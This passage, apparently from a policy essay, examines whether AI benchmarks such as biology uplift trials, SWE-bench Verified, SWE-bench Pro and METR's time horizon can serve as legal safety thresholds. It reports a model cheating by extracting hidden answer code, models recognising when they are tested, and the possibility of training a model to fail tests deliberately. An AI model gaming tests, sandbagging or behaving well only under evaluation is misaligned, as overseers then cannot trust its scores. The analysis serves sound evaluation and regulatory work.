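Ten trials therefore seem a reasonable minimum. Even with ten, a predicted uplift of 1.4 would be compatible with a result anywhere from about 0.6 to 3. Beyond ten, larger trials would help more than additional ones, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of successes in each trial.

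The models' scores must also vary widely. If all ten trials used models that score between 55% and 61%, the estimate of *b* would be nearly seven times as uncertain as with scores spread evenly from 20% to 60%. To get that wider spread, researchers would have to include old and weak models that no regulator is worried about.

METR says the Hong trial cost $1.9 million. Ten such trials would cost $19 million, which is little for the largest developers, though METR considers skilled staff scarcer than money. It also points out that most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap. With three models in each trial and two trials a year, researchers would have ten data points in under two years. The data points within a trial would not be fully independent, though, because the three models would share one comparison group. If that group happened to be unusually skilled,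 all three models would look less helpful than they are.

A good fit could still mislead, as bone density did with fluoride. If a developer trained a model heavily on troubleshooting questions, its score might rise much more than its usefulness, and a regression fitted to ordinarily trained models would not predict this.

### Objections to relying on trials

Any trial is partly out of date by the time its results are published. METR counts four new frontier models released while the Hong trial was running, and the researchers published about six months after the last session. A regression partly solves this problem, because researchers could predict a new model's uplift from its test score alone. But if the new model scores higher than any model in the trials, the prediction extrapolates beyond the data. METR proposes running trials about every six months to check whether the question tests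 still predict uplift, and using the tests to assess models released in between. It also suggests that researchers could run a trial continuously when the need is great, recruiting new participants as new models come out.

Uplift can grow even if the model stays the same, because people get better at using AI and other companies build tools on top of the model in the months after its release. Hong and colleagues warn that their result is not an estimate of the worst case.

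A second objection is that novices may not be the most dangerous users. The same model may be more useful to a trained biologist, who can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a common laboratory procedure 79 times more efficient. Hong's tasks would not detect such an improvement, because they measured only whether beginners could complete a procedure.

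Trials with experts are possible but harder. METR expects that it will be difficult to recruit teams of experts and to define success when the work is new. A regulator could qualify the question test for novices first and write a separate context of use for trained users later. Until then, the regulator would have to enforce the limits clause strictly, since a company might cite a low predicted uplift for novices as evidence that its model is safe for everyone.

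Guerra raises the broader difficulty that getting information from a model is one small step on a long path that also includes obtaining materials and producing the agent. Nobody can ethically test the whole path, so evaluators have to rely on what she calls "snapshots" of parts of it. Bone density researchers could check their surrogate against real fractures, but in a biology evaluation even the best available outcome, success in a supervised laboratory with the materials provided, is a substitute for the harm regulators want to prevent.

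### Acting before the evidence is complete

The most serious objection to requiring a regression is that people could die while researchers collect the data. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards without waiting for such data, because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. Scores on question tests influenced those decisions, according to Hindustan Times.

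A question test can support the claim "We can't rule it out", which is much weaker than "the model gives people substantial help". If a model troubleshoots experiments better than most virologists, the earlier argument that it is harmless no longer works, whether or not anyone has measured uplift. Acting on this evidence makes sense when unnecessary safeguards do much less harm than a missed danger would. They still do some harm, because filters sometimes refuse legitimate scientific questions, and METR expects this to matter more as models become more useful to scientists.

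METR's proposal to rely on tests between trials depends on the developer being able to tighten safeguards if a trial has worrying results. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this after release, so a precautionary rule for such a model should either take effect at a lower score or always apply before release.

A company can adopt a precaution on weak evidence and drop it later, but a legal duty tends to outlast the reasons for it. So if a regulator made a high score a provisional trigger for safeguards, along the lines of accelerated approval, it would have to decide in advance what trial result would lift the duty. A finding of "no significant difference" should not be enough, because a trial as small as Hong's would often find no significant difference even if the model doubled the odds of success.

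The regulator could instead require the trial to rule out an uplift above a stated level, such as 1.5. Hong's trial would fail, because the upper limit of its pooled estimate is 2.62. If AI truly made no difference, a trial would need at least 370 participants to meet that standard, about two and a half times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited.

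## Coding benchmarks and time horizons: when an accepted test stops measuring

If the trials to confirm a biology test take years, the test may no longer measure anything useful by the time they finish. Coding tests show how this can happen, because developers have reported scores on them for years and published audits of what went wrong.

### The life of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether an AI model can repair faults in real software. The problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report of the fault and the code as it stood before the original repair. The model's own repair must then pass all of a set of tests that the model has not seen. Some check whether the fault is gone, and others check whether the rest of the program still works.

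OpenAI used SWE-bench in its safety framework as one of several measures of whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for acting autonomously. Some of the benchmark's problems turned out to be hard or impossible to solve, which made models look less capable, and therefore safer, than they were. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives this as the reason OpenAI checked the problems by hand.

OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to review 1,699 problems. Three developers rated each problem, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the problems, mostly because the tests might reject a correct repair or the description was unclear. OpenAI kept 500 of the others and released them on August 13, 2024, as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, up from 16% on the original. The new set had a larger share of easy problems, but scores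 also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so the review probably removed many problems that no model could solve.

OpenAI warned that the problems were public, so models trained on internet text had probably seen some of them. The set was narrow, since only 45 of the 500 problems would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. Scores also depended heavily on the software that ran the model, with GPT-4 ranging from 2.7% to 28.3% on a smaller version of SWE-bench.

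Developers nevertheless made SWE-bench Verified a standard part of their release announcements. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures and reported the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The audit covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 82 of them (59.4%). One hidden test, for example, required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description did not mention, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for repairs that the description had not requested. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full set, so a model that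 solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

OpenAI also looked for signs that models had trained on the answers. It used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, the model's reasoning included a setting that it had apparently memorized from the project's release notes. OpenAI did not estimate how many points this exposure had added to any model's score.

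OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks. The research organization Epoch AI still publishes results for the older test but labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

In July 2026, OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Since only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 percentage points of that score must have come from broken tasks. Some of these have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes, so the flaws can raise scores as well as lower them.

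### If a law had named the test

Suppose a law passed in late 2024 had required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 85% on SWE-bench Verified. A model that solved every sound problem would have scored about 84% and been exempt, while a weaker model that had memorized some of the flawed answers might have crossed the threshold. A threshold of 70% would have worked for a while, but the best model had passed it by the second half of 2025, and the law would then not have distinguished the more dangerous models above it from the less dangerous ones.

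If the law had named the test but not the software for running it, developers could also have stayed under the threshold legally by choosing the weakest software available.

OpenAI retired the test by publishing a web page. If a law had required the test, legislators would have had to amend the law, and until then every developer would have had to keep running a test that its maker had abandoned. If lawmakers had quickly switched to SWE-bench Pro, they would have faced the same problem less than five months later. They could have left the choice of test to a regulator, but regulators can also be slow. For instance, the FDA's rubric for scoring security flaws is still tied to an old version of the scoring system.

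A legal threshold might also have changed which flaws became public. OpenAI had little to lose by publishing its audit. But a developer whose model scored just below a legal threshold because of flawed problems would have had a reason not to disclose them. A developer whose model scored just above it would have had a reason to pay for an audit. The regulator would therefore have heard mostly about errors that made models look too dangerous.

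### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, introduced in the March 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, is meant to be easier to interpret than a percentage of problems solved. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a four-hour horizon does not necessarily work for four hours, since models are often several times faster than people.

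METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's success to the human time. The curve can be written as:

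log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* × (log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time and *H* is the 50% horizon. The number *b* determines how steeply *p* falls with each doubling of task length. When *t* equals *H*, the right side is zero and *p* is 50%. If *H* is four hours and *b* is 0.6, the model should succeed on 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks.

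METR can estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, only if the test includes tasks the model usually fails. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Models soon caught up. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. On May 8, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

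The estimate becomes sensitive to individual tasks. Suppose the ten longest tasks each take people 16 hours, and a model solves seven. With *b* at 0.6, its horizon is about 43 hours. If it solves one more, the horizon rises to about 79 hours. METR has no tasks of either length to check these estimates against.

Cheating changed the result of METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

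| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

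METR usually counts an attempt as a failure if the model cheats. This is sensible for measuring honest work, but it would create a loophole in a safety law. A model that cheats on a task may also be able to complete it honestly, so the rule can understate its ability. The more such a model cheats, the shorter its measured time horizon and the safer it looks. A regulator would need to specify in the context of use how cheating will be scored, before seeing any results, and treat frequent cheating as a reason to investigate further.

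Time horizon estimates also depend on the people who set the human task times. METR (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in those times could shorten the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, though it can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, finds that including failed human attempts would lengthen horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between human testers could raise or lower a horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the post's analysis. AI wrote nearly all the code for the analysis, but it is public, so others can check it.

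In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analyzed results for 26 AI systems and questioned whether equal multiples of human time represent equal progress. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes. Increasing a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. These analyses suggest that the time horizon is better for tracking the industry's progress than for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a legal threshold.

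On November 20, 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

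OpenAI's results on its own research work are also lower than the benchmark horizons might suggest. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that by October the company's agents were completing 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. These tasks differ from METR's, so the two sets of results don't conflict. METR describes its tasks as cleaner than real work, and a regulator interested in automated AI research should not assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do 12 hours of a researcher's job.

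### How tests fail

The problems with these tests need different solutions, and a regulator that sees only an odd score may not know which problem it has.

| Problem | What happens | Usual effect on the score | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The strongest models solve nearly every sound item | Stops rising or becomes very uncertain | Count the sound items that models still fail |
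| Leaked items | Training data include the questions or answers | Too high | Compare scores on old and newly written items |
| Flawed scoring | The marking rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones | Too low or too high | Have experts check both passes and failures |
| Training toward the test | The developer trains the model on similar tasks | Rises more than useful ability does | Compare with a different test of the same ability |
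| Recognition of the test | The model behaves differently because it detects a test | Too low or too high | Compare with behavior in real use |

SWE-bench Verified had at least the first three problems. Flawed scoring lowered scores while leaked answers raised them, so the problems partly hid one another. The overall score looked plausible until OpenAI examined individual tasks.

A developer can train a model toward a test without seeing its questions or intending to mislead anyone. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Computer-marked tests are attractive for the same reason, so developers naturally train models on tasks that resemble them. In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer could instead train the model to fail on the tested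 subjects but leave it with related knowledge that would be just as useful to a criminal.

Test recognition is harder to deal with, because a model can still recognize a test when the questions are new but the format is familiar. Researchers reported in 2025 that leading models could often tell test conversations from real ones, much more reliably than by guessing. In June 2026, METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning extensively about the evaluation environment. A model that can identify a test could behave well only while being tested, though METR's observation doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 Sol changed its behavior.

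A pill has the same chemical effect whether or not anyone is running a trial. The closest medical equivalent to an AI model that behaves differently when tested is a patient who guesses which treatment she received and reports feeling better because of it. Drug companies can also influence the result by choosing an endpoint, a comparison treatment or a group of patients likely to favor their product. The FDA can object to these choices when it reviews the trial plan. An AI regulator would face developers with similar incentives and a product that may respond to the test itself.

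### Benchmark lifetimes compared with qualification

Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025. About 14 months later, in September 2026, it declared that models had exhausted the set.

| Test | In use from | Problem announced | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026: flaws and leaked answers | 18 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | September 2026: ceiling | 14 months |
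| SWE-bench Pro, as OpenAI's recommended test | February 2026 | July 2026: flaws | Less than 5 months |
| METR's 228-task set | January 2026 | May 2026: unreliable above 16 hours | Just over 3 months |

If someone had applied to qualify each of these tests on its first day, and the regulator had met the FDA's 19-month target, problems with all four would have been announced before the decision. These are well-known tests that failed, so they may not be typical. Some, including METR's, remain useful for weaker models. But the announcement dates probably overstate how long the tests worked well, because flaws and leaks exist before anyone reports them.

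METR's trend offers a way to estimate how long a test with a known upper limit will last:

remaining life = doubling time × log₂(longest reliable horizon / best current horizon)

METR's 2025 paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, while Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months. At the faster pace, a test that is reliable up to 16 hours will last eight months if the best model's horizon is four hours at the start. To last 19 months, the test would have to start with a limit about 27 times the best model's horizon. If that model had a 12-hour horizon, the test would need tasks that take a person more than 300 hours, or about eight working weeks. METR would have to pay several experts to attempt each task, and some of them would fail.

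### Remedies and their costs

The simplest safeguard is an expiry date. A one-year limit would have ended reliance on SWE-bench Verified in August 2025 unless a review had renewed it. That review might have revealed the flaws six months earlier. But a fixed date would have been too late for SWE-bench Pro, so the regulator could also require a review when any model solves, say, 80% of the items. The main drawback is that reliance on the test may lapse before a replacement is ready. The regulator would then have to judge each model individually, and a developer might delay a release in the hope of easier treatment.

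A regulator could keep a large bank of secret questions, use a different selection for each evaluation and retire those that may have leaked. This protects against memorized answers, but secrecy makes flawed scoring harder to find. Independent engineers could examine SWE-bench's questions and tests because they were public. With a secret bank, developers and the public would have to trust the regulator's reviewers, although publishing retired questions would let outsiders check at least part of their work.

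Questions are also hard to keep secret during the test, because a company that hosts the model can record them. METR therefore runs its private tasks on open-source models only through hosts that agree not to keep data. Replacing questions is also expensive. OpenAI found AI agents useful for spotting broken tasks, but METR's experience suggests that models can't yet design good evaluations without people.

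Renewing a test's questions makes scores harder to compare over time. A standard solution is to run several models on both the old and new questions. If the same models score an average of eight points higher on the new set, the regulator might raise a threshold of 60% to 68%. But the gap may differ between strong and weak models, and a leak of the old questions may have raised only the old scores. When METR expanded its tasks in January 2026, the estimates for existing models changed mainly because of the new tasks and random variation. METR did not re-estimate every older model, and it skipped some because they were far from the leading models at release. A legal record would need fuller coverage, so developers would have to keep old models available for comparison.

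A regulator could qualify the rules for writing questions, running the model and marking the answers, instead of qualifying 500 particular questions. The EMA did something similar when it qualified the whole procedure around AIM-NASH. The time horizon seems well suited to this approach because it is measured in human hours, so METR could replace every task and still report results in the same unit.

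Measurements in this unit can change with the choice of human testers or because of small errors in analysis. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. If a law had used those measurements, some models near a threshold might have changed category without being retested. Two laboratories could also follow the same written procedure and produce tests of different difficulty. The regulator would have to compare laboratories by having them test the same models, and developers would have to accept results from questions that nobody had qualified individually.

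The FDA accepts plans in which the maker of a medical AI device describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and how it will control the risks. The developer of an AI evaluation could similarly agree in advance to replace up to a quarter of the questions each year, as long as experts check the new ones and a fixed group of models gets similar results before and after the change.

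This is faster than starting again, and it lets outsiders see the rules before any change. But the developer can only plan for problems it expects. It can prepare for leaked questions, but may not know in advance how to test a model that recognizes the new questions as a test. Many small changes can also add up to a different test, a problem the EMA raised with AIM-NASH. The regulator could require a new qualification once the developer has replaced half of the original questions.

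Some tests will fail before their expiry date, in ways that no plan covers. The FDA can modify or rescind a qualification under section 507, but there appears to be no public case of it rescinding one, so its record gives little guidance on how quickly a regulator would withdraw a test that had stopped working.

An AI regulator would need a faster procedure. It could suspend a test as soon as an outside researcher presented credible evidence of a serious flaw, then decide within a few weeks whether to restore, modify or rescind it. Developers should also have to report flaws they find, including those that make their own models look safer. The regulator would have to re-examine past decisions that relied on the test, and companies would have reason to object if they had delayed a model or paid for safeguards because of a score the regulator no longer accepted. OpenAI could retract its recommendation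 of SWE-bench Pro with a single announcement because it had not required other companies to delay models or pay for safeguards.
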